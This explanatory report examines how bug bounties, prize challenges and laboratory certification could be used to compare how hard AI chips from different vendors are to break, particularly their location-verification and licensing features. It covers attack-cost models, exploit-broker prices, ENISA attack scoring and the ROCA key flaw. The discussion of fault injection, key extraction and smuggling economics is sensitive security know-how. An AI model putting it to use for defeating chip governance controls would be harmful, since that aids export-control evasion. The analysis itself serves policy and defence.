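# Bug bounties and public hacking contests as evidence for comparing the hardware security of different vendors

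## The comparison problem: governance features on chips from several vendors

A bug bounty is a vendor's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in its products. A hacking contest is a scheduled event at which attackers demonstrate flaws in listed products under common rules. Companies pay for both mainly to fix the flaws that are found. The results are also evidence of how hard a product is to break, because they show what outsiders managed to do and sometimes what resources they needed. A buyer or regulator could use this evidence to compare hardware from different vendors.

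Governments may soon need to compare the security of AI chips from different vendors. The US Congress is close to requiring that advanced AI chips sent abroad include a way to check their location. Several companies make these chips, each with its own security design. If the location check is strong on one vendor's chip and weak on another's, the rule may do little more than shift purchases to the vendor with the weaker check.

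### AI chips and their governance features

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs many multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the computation in training and running a neural network. The best-known kind is the data-centre GPU, which developed from the graphics processor. NVIDIA sells most of them, AMD and Intel sell competing products, and Google designs its own accelerators. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, put high-end data-centre AI chips at under 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. They also argue that hardware is a promising place to apply rules, because a few companies control its supply and nobody can copy a chip the way they can copy data or code.

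A governance feature is a function on an AI chip that reports or limits where or how someone uses the chip. The one nearest to deployment is location verification. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a version in which a server in a known place sends the chip a short message, or ping, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a device no more than about 1,500 kilometres away. Someone trying to cheat can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot speed it up. The method is weaker at establishing which device replied. The chip has to sign its reply with a secret key that no other device holds, and an owner who extracted that key could have an ordinary computer in Singapore reply in place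 of a chip in Shenzhen.

Offline licensing makes a chip work only while it holds a valid licence. The chip counts its own operations against the licence, and when the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner obtains another. *Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, 2024) describes a design that puts this check in a security module, a hardened component that blocks the chip from operating if its firmware or licence is out of date.

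Usage reporting would let an owner prove facts about a workload, such as how much computation a training run used or how many accelerators worked on it together, without handing over the model or the data. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, proposes the most ambitious version. It would add a "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that wipes the secrets and disables the chip when it detects tampering. IFP says developing this would take a research programme of about three years and $30 million.

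These features depend on secure boot and attestation, which many chips already have. Secure boot lets a chip start only software signed with an approved key. Attestation is a chip's signed statement of its identity and the software it runs, which someone elsewhere can verify. An owner who gets past secure boot can load firmware that miscounts operations or ignores an expired licence, and can hide this from outsiders if they can also forge attestation.

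### Legal and commercial status in late 2026

The Chip Security Act, the US bill that would make some form of tracking compulsory, was not yet law in early December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee voted 42 to 0 for it on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, the last lawmaker whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the final package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it still has to pass this one.

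The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*).

The publicly quoted passages of the Chip Security Act set no level of attack that a mechanism has to withstand. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism can be software, firmware,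 hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits count. On Rehman's reading, any one of about four options is enough, and the Commerce Department picks which. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) ranks the ping as the toughest option, alongside facility inspections and "company attestations", which here seem to mean a firm's own declarations rather than cryptographic attestation. Eastland's sources said that the bill changed very little in the final negotiations, so this latitude over the type and strength of the mechanism has probably survived.

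Industry has disputed whether tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, later said that people at NVIDIA had told him they could do it, though never in writing, and the company did not confirm his account. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a different objection, that a compulsory location feature gives attackers one more way into the systems that the chips run. If that is right, a badly built feature is worse than a useless one because it also endangers honest customers.

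NVIDIA has meanwhile acted before the law requires it to. On 30 November 2026 it announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of chips during Commerce Department audits. The tool had begun as an opt-in service and already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that NVIDIA had disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply.

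NVIDIA's technical introduction to Fleet Intelligence describes an agent, a small program that runs on the server housing the GPUs and streams readings to a cloud service. For attestation, the agent collects measurements from each GPU, signed with certificates held on the device, and a second NVIDIA service compares them with the expected values, daily or on demand. Attestation works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, although Fleet Intelligence monitors those too. NVIDIA does not explain in the introduction how the service establishes location. That is a serious omission for anyone judging the tool as a barrier to smuggling, because the customer owns the server and can alter any reading that the GPU itself has not signed.

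Licences that stop a whole AI accelerator when they expire are further off and remain a proposal. CNAS points out that some chip firms offer licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025) reported NVIDIA's assurance that its chips contain no "kill switch".

### The owner as attacker

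A governance feature has to enforce a government's rule against the chip's owner, whereas most computer security protects the owner from somebody else. The attacker can therefore keep the chip on a bench for months, open the package, attach probes and alter the power supply. The owner can also experiment on spare chips. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Someone with that many chips could ruin a few dozen while learning how to defeat the rest.

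Such an attacker may be backed by a state. O'Gara and colleagues want protections that hold against well-resourced attackers "potentially up to and including state-level actors". But according to both CNAS papers, commercial versions of these mechanisms are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Physical access allows two classes of attack that hardware evaluators worry about a good deal. Fault injection disturbs a chip, for instance with a brief dip in its supply voltage or an electromagnetic pulse, so that it skips or garbles a step such as the signature check in secure boot. Side-channel analysis extracts secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, such as small variations in its power use or radio emissions while it computes with a key. Neither needs a software bug, and a vendor often cannot fully fix the weakness with an update.

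The protection a chip needs depends on where it is. CNAS distinguishes between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. An owner who expects inspections has to hide any damage, so a chip that permanently shows signs of tampering may be enough. Where inspectors can't go, those signs don't deter tampering, so the chip has to resist the attack itself.

### Why buyers would move to the weakest vendor

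If one vendor's location check is hard to defeat and another's is easy, a buyer who intends to divert chips has a reason to order from the second vendor. The first vendor's spending on protection then stops very little smuggling and may even reduce its sales. Protection across the whole market is therefore close to that of the most easily defeated chip that still meets the buyer's needs.

This prediction is based on incentives. The features are not yet compulsory, so buyers have had little reason to avoid them by choosing other chips. The closest observed behaviour is substitution between one vendor's products. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who bought large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming GPUs and connected them for AI training, in breach of the company's terms of service. They note that this can be cheaper than buying data-centre chips or can avoid export-controlled products.

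Changing vendors is harder than changing models. The buyer may have to rewrite software, accept slower chips or wait for supply, so some buyers will stay with their current vendor even when a rival's protection is weaker. A small difference in strength between two vendors would probably shift few purchases, while a tenfold difference could shift many. This makes the regulator's task somewhat easier, because a usable comparison only has to detect large differences.

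### Attack cost, paid once and paid per chip

The quantity to compare is attack cost: the money, time, skill and equipment an attacker needs to defeat a stated protection. It has two parts. Development cost is what the attacker pays once, to find an attack and make it work. Per-device cost is what the attacker pays again for each further unit. For *n* chips,

total attack cost = development cost + *n* × per-device cost.

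In a hypothetical comparison of two chips, an attack that defeats chip A's location check costs $2 million to develop and then $100 per unit. For chip B, the attack costs $50,000 to develop and then $5,000 per unit.

| Units attacked | Total for chip A | Total for chip B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000,100 | $55,000 |
| 2,400 | $2,240,000 | $12,050,000 |

A smuggler with a consignment the size of the Malaysian one will prefer A, at a cost of about $930 a chip against about $5,020 for the other. A looks by far the stronger chip only when judged by the first successful break. The total costs for the two chips are equal at roughly 400 units.

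Design choices affect development cost and per-device cost differently. If every unit of a model shares one secret key, an attacker who extracts it once has almost no per-device cost afterwards, whereas separate keys force the attacker to repeat the extraction on every chip. A method that destroys one chip in ten also adds a tenth of a chip's price to each attempt. Once somebody publishes a working method, the next attacker's development cost falls to the cost of copying it.

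### Two kinds of evidence

In laboratory certification, an accredited laboratory evaluates a product against a published standard, and a product that passes receives a certificate. The vendor usually pays for the evaluation. The laboratory often sees design documents that outsiders never get. It works through known classes of attack, using a points system to score each by the time, skill and equipment it takes. Products evaluated to the same standard and level face broadly the same requirements, which a comparison needs. But the laboratory's hours are limited, and much of the detail stays confidential. If two chips have the same certificate, a regulator can tell from the certificates that both met the requirements, but not whether one met them narrowly and the other by a wide margin.

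In open adversarial testing, such as bug bounties and hacking contests, attackers from outside the vendor and its hired laboratory try to break the product. A prize challenge is narrower and offers a reward for one defined break of one product within a set period. In January 2024, CNAS suggested a public prize of this general kind for today's AI chips. A research device is a unit the vendor has unlocked so that outsiders can study its inner layers without first having to break in. Participants choose their own methods, and a demonstrated break is strong evidence of a weakness. An absence of breaks is much harder to interpret. The protection may be strong, or the reward may have been too small to interest anyone able to defeat it. The rules may also have excluded physical attacks by the owner, which are the attacks that matter for a governance feature.

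## How a prize can measure the cost of an attack

The absence of successful attacks on a product is easier to interpret when outsiders could have earned a known sum for one. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) bases a measure of security on this idea. The paper covers packaged software, but its argument also applies to any other product that outsiders can buy and attack.

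### Schechter's cost to break

Schechter defined the cost to break a system as "the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability" in it. Cryptographers estimate a similar cost for a cipher by pricing the cheapest equipment that could carry out the best known attack. Nobody can calculate this cost for a whole product, because the best attack usually depends on a flaw that nobody has found yet. Schechter wanted to use a market to estimate it instead. In *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), he used the market price for finding, demonstrating and reporting a defect as the measure of quality.

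Buying a flaw puts an upper bound on the cost of breaking a product. If a tester sells the vendor a working flaw for $100, a criminal could have bought it for the same price, so breaking the product costs at most $100. An offer that nobody takes up gives a lower bound. The vendor promises a fixed sum for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop. By then, Schechter argued, anyone able to find a flaw for less than the reward would have done so. He cited the security company RSA, which offered up to $200,000 to anyone who could break keys of the kind its cryptosystem used.

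Together, the two bounds allow a comparison between vendors. *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004) gives an invented example in which a company has a standing offer of $250 for flaws in its own product and buys one in a rival's product for $100. If both bounds hold, the company's own product is harder to break. Neither the company nor a regulator would need the rival's cooperation to make this comparison, but it no longer holds once the rival fixes the flaw. Schechter therefore wanted a trusted third party to confirm the purchase and the price while keeping the flaw secret from the rival.

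The upper bound is more reliable than the lower bound because it comes from an actual sale. But it measures what an attacker pays, which can be much less than what it cost to find the flaw. Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) put the price of a notorious Windows flaw at $4,000, but the sellers were offering it to anyone who would pay, so they could spread their costs over many buyers.

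### A reward that rises until someone claims it

A vendor that starts with a large fixed reward will overpay for easy flaws. Schechter's alternative was to start low and raise the offer over time. As Ozment describes it, the scheme runs like this:

1. The vendor announces a small starting reward and raises it at a steady rate.
2. A tester with a flaw submits a working demonstration to the third party, which checks that the flaw is real and new.
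3. The first person to report the flaw receives the reward at its current level, or a set fraction of it if the flaw is minor. Anyone who reports the same flaw later gets nothing.
4. The vendor fixes the flaw, and the reward drops back to its starting level and begins to climb again.

In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and grows by a dollar an hour. (He writes "a day", but his figures are only correct for an hourly increase.) After ten hours, a tester reports a minor defect worth a tenth of the reward and collects $11. Two months later, fourteen days after the most recent report, the reward stands at $436. The vendor then releases the product.

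A tester who has already found a flaw would like to wait for the reward to rise, but somebody else may report it first. Suppose one person can find a flaw for $2,000 and the next most capable person needs $5,000. The first has to claim before the reward reaches about $5,000, when the second would start work. The reward claimed therefore tends towards the second-lowest cost, and is a good estimate of the lowest cost only if several people have similar abilities. If only one person is capable of finding the flaw, they have no pressure to claim early.

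The scheme also depends on different people finding the same flaws. Eric Rescorla, in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, assumed that flaws are found more or less at random. If he is right, a tester who finds a flaw can wait, because rivals are unlikely to find the same one. Ozment assumed that some flaws are easier to find than others, so searchers tend to find the same ones. In his later doctoral thesis, he reported strong anecdotal evidence that independent rediscovery happens. This supports Schechter's scheme but doesn't show how often it would work.

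The vendor can forecast the bill. Ozment's formula is

budget = rate of increase × duration + number of flaws × starting reward.

A reward that starts at $10,000 and rises by $1,000 a day would cost at most $415,000 over a year in which testers found five flaws.

### Ozment's auction

Ozment noticed that offering a reward that rises until someone claims it is an auction with one buyer and many sellers. It is the reverse of a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until a buyer accepts it. He preferred this format to sealed bids because some reward is always on offer, so someone who comes across a flaw on the black market can claim the reward immediately. Sealed bids need fixed rounds, and criminals could use the flaw in the meantime.

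A tester may work on a product for months and find nothing to sell, whereas most auction theory assumes that bidders already have something to sell. Ozment treats this effort as an entry cost. Part of it is learning how the product works, which a tester does only once, so a long programme is more attractive than a short one. He suggests a high opening reward to attract testers, public credit for those who find flaws, and a commitment to run the programme for a minimum period or until it has paid out a minimum sum.

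He also worked through ways to cheat. They affect the measurement differently:

| Conduct | Effect on the reading | Ozment's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Testers agree to hold back reports until the reward is high | Product looks harder to break | Keep the number of testers secret |
| An employee plants flaws for an outside partner to report | Product looks easier to break | Penalties and sting operations |
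| The vendor uses a proxy to report a planted flaw and so reset a large reward | Product looks easier to break | Harm to the vendor's own reputation |
| The vendor stops early or does not pay | Testers stay away, so the product looks harder to break | A third party holds the money and decides claims |
| A tester reports a flaw, then resells it before the fix | Little effect, but customers are less safe | Withhold part of the reward if attacks appear |

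A vendor that disputes claims or pays slowly will drive testers away. Its reward will then go unclaimed for a reason unrelated to security, but the vendor can still advertise the unclaimed reward. Ozment thought that vendors could use such tricks against testers but had no workable way to cheat their customers, which seems too optimistic.

### When a researcher enters

Suppose a prize pays *R* and an attempt costs a researcher *c*, counting time, ruined chips and hired equipment. The researcher wins with probability *p* and bears the cost either way. The expected profit is *p* × *R* − *c*, so a researcher who cares only about money enters if

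*p* × *R* > *c*, which is the same as *R* > *c* / *p*.

If an attempt costs $30,000 and has a one-in-five chance of winning, the prize has to exceed $150,000 for the attempt to be profitable on average. A prize of $100,000 would attract nobody in this position, even though it is more than three times the cost of trying.

The chance of winning has two parts. Let *q* be the chance that the work produces a working attack, and *w* the chance that a working attack then wins the prize. The researcher may find an attack and still lose because someone else was faster, the rules excluded the method or the vendor refused to pay. Since *p* = *q* × *w*, the condition becomes

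*c* / *q* < *w* × *R*.

The left side is the expected spending per working attack, which for the most efficient attacker is Schechter's cost to break. An unclaimed $100,000 prize therefore supports a lower bound of $100,000 on that cost only if a successful attacker was certain to be paid. If the probability of payment, *w*, is one half, the bound is $50,000. Bounties usually pay only the first person to report a flaw, so each additional entrant lowers *w* for the others. *Navigating vulnerability markets and bug bounty programs* (Zrahia, 2024) compares this arrangement to a tournament.

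A prize can also go unclaimed by chance. If one researcher enters with a one-in-five chance of success, the prize will probably go unclaimed even though the attack was worth trying. Fourteen such entrants, working independently, are needed to bring the chance of no success below 5%, since 0.8 to the fourteenth power is about 0.044. An unclaimed prize is therefore much weaker evidence if it attracted two teams than if it attracted twenty.

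The condition leaves out motives other than money. Fame or curiosity will lead some people to take part for a lower prize, and fear of a lawsuit will deter others. Ozment also assumed that testers are indifferent to risk, which is hard to believe of a freelancer who stands to lose $30,000 four times out of five.

### What an unclaimed prize proves

An unclaimed prize is evidence that a product is expensive to break only if people capable of the attack knew about the prize, had access to the product, had enough time, trusted the organiser to pay and had no better buyer. The result doesn't show whether any of these conditions failed.

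Giving testers access is harder for chips than for software. Schechter wanted every tester to have "full and complete" access, and Ozment mainly worried that people would pretend to be testers to get free copies. An organiser can't copy a data-centre GPU, and a physical attack may destroy several. If researchers have to buy their own, the price of the chips becomes part of *c*, and the more expensive product looks more secure for that reason alone.

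Even a well-run prize mostly measures the cost of developing an attack, because the winner has to succeed only once. If the hypothetical chips A and B each carried a $100,000 prize, somebody would probably win the prize for B, which is cheap to break the first time, while the prize for A went unclaimed. But A is cheaper to defeat across a large consignment. To measure the cost per device, the organiser would also need to have the winner repeat the attack on fresh units, and record the time, equipment and losses.

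How large an unclaimed prize is large enough depends on what an attack is worth to a real attacker. Ozment suggested that a product can safely protect information worth no more, in total, than the unclaimed reward. Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, worked out the value of a flaw to a thief who uses it on one victim after another. If each theft brings an expected profit of *g* and has a probability *d* of exposing the flaw, after which the vendor fixes it, the thief can expect to make

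*g* × (1 + (1 − *d*) + (1 − *d*)² + …) = *g* / *d*.

In a hypothetical case, a smuggler uses a hardware flaw to make $5,000 on each diverted chip, with a 1-in-500 chance each time of giving the method away. The flaw would be worth $2.5 million to the smuggler, assuming an endless supply of identical targets, so an unclaimed prize of $100,000 would give little assurance that the chip is secure. Doubling the chance of exposure would halve the flaw's value, so inspections that raise that chance can make up for some weakness in the chip.

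### Outside buyers

Schechter expected the vendor's reward to draw flaws from the black market, because whoever held one could sell it a second time to the vendor. Ozment noted an exception for flaws worth more to criminals than the reward. Zrahia, following earlier researchers, also describes a grey market, where people legally but anonymously trade flaws that the buyer may use for attack. Exploit brokers in this market buy working attacks from researchers and resell them, typically to governments.

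Some brokers advertise the prices they pay. Those below are all for attacks on phones and come from reports by Fortune (2016), Security Affairs and SecurityWeek, and from SC Media's *Crowdfense expands exploit acquisition program*. iOS is the iPhone's operating system.

| Year | Broker | Advertised price |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million for iOS |
| 2016 | Zerodium and Exodus | $500,000 for iOS |
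| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million for iOS or Android, with no action needed from the phone's user |
| 2023 | Operation Zero | Up to $20 million for a complete attack on iOS or Android |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million for iOS, up to $5 million for Android |

Suppose a phone maker had offered a $1 million prize in 2024 for an attack on its phone, and nobody had claimed it. A researcher who could develop the attack for $300,000 would have had good reason to sell it to Crowdfense, an exploit broker, instead of claiming the prize. The unclaimed prize would therefore be consistent with a development cost of $300,000 as well as one of $3 million.

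Broker prices are also a poor measure of the cost of breaking a device, because they depend on demand too. Zerodium halved its price for iOS exploits within about a year, but iPhones probably hadn't become half as hard to attack. A higher price for iOS than for Android could mean that iOS is harder to break, or that the brokers' customers are more eager to get into iPhones.

Advertised prices can also be far from what sellers receive. Peter Williams, a manager at a US defence contractor, stole eight of his employer's hacking tools and signed contracts worth $4 million to sell them to Operation Zero, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. The broker paid him $1.3 million, SecurityWeek reported, or about $160,000 a tool if he delivered all eight. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* describes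 the goods as exploit components, so this payment can't fairly be compared with the $20 million offered for a complete attack. It is still better evidence than an advertised price of what a broker actually pays.

A vendor can pay less than brokers do and still attract some researchers. Stephen Sims, who teaches exploit writing and sells his own work, told Infosecurity Magazine (*The Murky Market for Zero-Day Bugs*) that people who sell to brokers cannot discuss the flaw afterwards and can wait up to six months for payment. Some researchers will accept less from a vendor so that they can publish or avoid arming a government, but nobody has measured how much less. The price of an attack is even harder to estimate for AI chips, because phone exploit prices are no guide to what a smuggler or a state would pay.

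### Counting finds per hour

An organiser that records how long people worked can estimate how quickly they find flaws without relying on the size of the prize. The usual starting point is the Poisson model, in which finds are independent and occur at a constant average rate. If the rate is *λ* finds per hour, the probability of no finds in *T* hours is *e* to the power −*λT*.

Suppose a team works for 5,000 hours and finds nothing. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value at which this result would have had only a 5% chance:

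*e*^(−5,000*λ*) = 0.05

*λ* = −ln(0.05) / 5,000 ≈ 3.0 / 5,000 = 0.0006 per hour.

The true rate could be as high as 0.6 finds per 1,000 hours, or one find in about 1,670 hours. At an assumed $150 an hour, the labour cost of a find would be $250,000 or more. This bound holds for people with skills and equipment similar to the participants', but may not hold for a better-equipped laboratory.

Comparing two products takes much more data. Suppose people spend equal hours on each, and one product yields flaws at twice the rate of the other. Each find then has a two-in-three chance of being in the weaker product, against one in two if the rates were equal. The question is how many finds it takes to tell a coin that lands heads two-thirds of the time from a fair one. For a two-sided test at the 5% level (a 5% risk of declaring a difference between equal products) with 80% power (an 80% chance of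 detecting the twofold difference), the standard approximation is

*n* = [1.96 × √(½ × ½) + 0.84 × √(⅔ × ⅓)]² / (⅔ − ½)²

*n* = (0.98 + 0.40)² / 0.0278 ≈ 68,

or about 70 finds in total once one allows for the approximation. The hours needed depend on the rates. The table assumes that the weaker product yields 0.6 finds per 1,000 hours.

| True difference in rate | Finds needed, both products together | Hours needed on each product |
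|---|---|---|
| Twofold | about 70 | about 78,000 |
| Threefold | about 30 | about 37,500 |
| Tenfold | about 9 | about 13,600 |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 78,000 hours is 39 years of one person's work on each product. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a bounty on experimental secure processors in which participants logged about 13,000 hours in total. So no ordinary programme could detect a twofold difference between two hardened chips, but a large one could detect a tenfold difference, which is closer to the gap that would lead buyers to switch vendors.

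Small counts are easy to overinterpret. If researchers spend equal hours on two equally secure products and find five flaws in total, all five will be in the same product about 6% of the time. When one product has no flaws found, the other needs at least six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

The model's weakest assumption is that testers find flaws at a constant rate. They find the easy flaws first, so the rate usually falls as they go on, and it can jump when someone publishes a new technique. One insight may also reveal several related flaws, and this clustering makes the real uncertainty larger than the table shows.

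### Scoring by survival time

The WhibOx contests, which cryptographers began in 2017, rank designs by how long they withstand attack. Designers submit a program that encrypts data with a secret key hidden in its code. Attackers receive the source code and try to extract the key. They have complete control over the program, much as a chip's owner has over the chip. In the 2017 contest, a program earned points for as long as it stayed unbroken, and attackers' reward for breaking it rose with time, as in Schechter's scheme.

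Attackers broke all 94 programs in that contest, and only 13 survived more than a day. The strongest, by Alex Biryukov and Aleksei Udovenko, lasted 28 days, more than twice as long as the next. If the contest had recorded only whether each program was broken, all 94 would have looked equally secure.

Days are a rough measure of effort, since ten teams may attack one program while nobody attacks another. A single break time is also very noisy. Under the constant-rate model, if two equally strong programs are each broken once, one will last at least twice as long as the other in two cases out of three. The gap between minutes and weeks in the 2017 results is large enough to be meaningful, but the order of two neighbours in the ranking may be due to chance. If nobody breaks any of the designs before the deadline, as could easily happen with a few well-protected chips, they all get the same score.

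### Payouts and bug counts

Vendors tend to publish the number of flaws outsiders have reported and the total paid for them, but products can't be ranked by either figure. Ozment showed the problem with counts by continuing his invented example. The company that invites testers ends up with four reported flaws, all fixed. Its competitor, which has invited nobody, advertises that its own product has none and takes the first company's customers.

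A vendor's total payout depends on both the number of flaws reported and the prices the vendor chose. A vendor that pays $1,000 each for a hundred flaws and one that pays $100,000 for a single flaw have both spent $100,000. The largest single payout is only an upper bound on the cost of that one attack, because the finder might have accepted much less. A vendor that pays more may also report more flaws simply because more people looked, including flaws that also exist in the products of a rival that pays less and doesn't know about them.

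## Laboratory certification and what independent attackers later found

Most laboratory certification of secure chips follows Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of IT products. The vendor states what the product should protect, the laboratory tests it, and a certification body, usually a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The most demanding level of attack testing, AVA_VAN.5, is common for chips in bank cards and passports. Google's phone security chip has also reached it.

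A certificate comes with few legal guarantees. In a certificate from September 2024, the German certification body BSI stated that the document was "not an endorsement of the IT Product" and carried no warranty (BSI, 2024).

### How a laboratory scores an attack

The scoring rules for chips are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The scores given here come from the February 2025 draft of version 2. The document's download page lists the final text, dated 16 December 2025, as the one that applies.

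The general Common Criteria method gives an attack a single set of points. Chip evaluators instead score finding an attack separately from repeating it, as GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips, notes in training slides. According to ENISA, they do this because people who rely on chip certificates need to know what an attack requires once someone has published a script for it online. The rules therefore assume that a different person repeats the attack, following step-by-step instructions from whoever found it.

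| Factor | Points for finding the attack | Points for repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 (under an hour) to 5 (over a month); 6 beyond four months | 0 to 8; 10 beyond four months |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 2, expert 5, experts in several fields 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | 0 (public) to 9 (known to a few individuals) | 0 to 5 |
| Samples of the chip | 0 (fewer than 10) to 3 (more than 100) | 0 to 6 |
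| Equipment | None 0, standard 1, specialised 3, bespoke 5, several bespoke kinds 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 |
| Special test samples from the vendor | 0 to 9 | Not allowed |

The equipment classes depend mainly on purchase price. Standard equipment costs up to €10,000, specialised equipment up to €200,000 and bespoke equipment more than that. A workstation for disturbing a chip's supply voltage is standard, a high-end laser workstation is specialised, and a high-end focused ion beam, which can cut and rewire a chip's circuits, is bespoke.

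The laboratory adds up the points. A total of 31 or more means the chip resists attackers of "High" potential. Totals of 25 to 30 correspond to "Moderate", 21 to 24 to "Enhanced-Basic" and 16 to 20 to "Basic", and anything lower earns no rating. To pass AVA_VAN.5, a chip must have no workable attack that scores below 31.

In one of ENISA's worked examples, an attacker bypasses an authentication check by using a laser to inject a fault into a vulnerable chip in a simple package.

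| Factor | Finding | Repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Under a month: 3 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 2 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Samples | Fewer than 10: 0 | Fewer than 10: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Special test samples | Not needed: 0 | Not allowed |
| Subtotal | 8 | 10 |

The total is 18, or Basic, so this chip would fail at AVA_VAN.5 by a wide margin. ENISA then scores the same chip in packages that are harder to open. The score rises to 21 if the attacker has to remove another package stacked on top and cut through a circuit board, and to 24 if a second chip is glued on and the target won't run without it. The chip itself is no better in either case, but an attacker will probably ruin more units while opening it.

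### What a total hides

The points for finding an attack roughly match its development cost, and the points for repeating it roughly match its cost per device. The laboratory adds the two together, so the total hides the distinction that matters most to a smuggler with thousands of chips.

Suppose experts in several fields spend more than a month and 20 sample chips on a specialised bench, and produce a program that any owner can run on an ordinary computer in under an hour. Finding the attack scores 16 (5 + 7 + 1 + 3) and repeating it scores 2, for a total of 18, the same as the laser attack. Running the program on a consignment of 2,400 chips would take at most 2,400 hours, or 100 days, on one computer. The laser attack would take more than six years on one bench if each chip took at least a day.

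In the extreme case where the first attack reveals a master key that every unit shares, the rules give no points for repeating the attack. A regulator comparing AI chips would still need both subtotals, which laboratories record in a technical report that buyers don't normally see.

The points for samples also suit cheap products. Nine smartcards cost almost nothing, so an attack that uses them up gets zero points for samples. An attack that uses up nine data-centre GPUs would also get zero, although at an assumed $30,000 each they would cost $270,000.

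### What the scores add to a bounty

The level on a certificate indicates how capable an attacker the chip is supposed to withstand. A bounty has no equivalent, since nobody knows who looked at the product or how hard they tried. ENISA also publishes a list of attack types that every laboratory has to consider, including opening the chip, fooling its sensors, fault injection, side-channel analysis, attacks on the random number generator and misuse of factory test features. Many vendor bounties exclude such physical attacks.

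Besides the design documents, the laboratory may receive "open samples", which are chips that run the evaluator's own test software or have some firmware protections switched off. These resemble research devices, and an evaluator can use one to find weak spots quickly before attacking the product as sold. The laboratory has to score how difficult the attack would be without an open sample, and separately score the attack it carried out, adding points for how closely the vendor guards such samples. The lower of the two scores normally counts.

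This help partly makes up for a short test. ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, or roughly 500 hours. Under the constant-rate model, 500 hours without a find would rule out only rates above about six finds per 1,000 hours. At $150 an hour, the labour for each find would then cost $25,000 or more. An outsider without documents or open samples would presumably need longer, though nobody publishes an estimate of how much longer.

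The industry group that developed the smartcard method intended to create a common scale. Slides by CESTI LETI, a French evaluation laboratory, list "comparable results of evaluations" among the group's aims. According to the same slides, smartcards needed their own table because the field moved very fast and powerful attacks were not necessarily costly.

However, the scale is the same only within a class of product. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) sets separate rules for equipment in protective enclosures, with an extra factor for the attacker's window of opportunity. An AI accelerator is a large processor on a circuit board in a server, and does not fit neatly into either class. A regulator would have to choose one table and apply it to every vendor.

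Scoring also involves a good deal of judgement. Evaluators often estimate the effort needed to repeat an attack instead of repeating it. The vendor can challenge the score, and the certification body decides if the parties can't agree. These discussions are private, so an outsider can't check whether two vendors got equally strict treatment.

### ROCA: a flaw in how certified chips made keys

Infineon, a German chipmaker, supplies security chips for identity cards, laptops and login tokens. In 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues reported in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* that a software library on these chips generated weak RSA keys. The flaw became known as ROCA. Chips with the library had passed Common Criteria evaluation.

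An RSA key depends on two large secret primes. Their product is public, and the key is safe as long as nobody can work back from the product to the primes. To save time, Infineon's library built each prime *p* from a pattern:

*p* = *k* × *M* + (65537^*a* mod *M*).

*M* is a fixed product of many small primes, so only *k* and *a* vary from key to key. This leaves far fewer possible primes than a random choice would. The pattern also shows in the public key, so anyone can recognise a vulnerable key almost at once.

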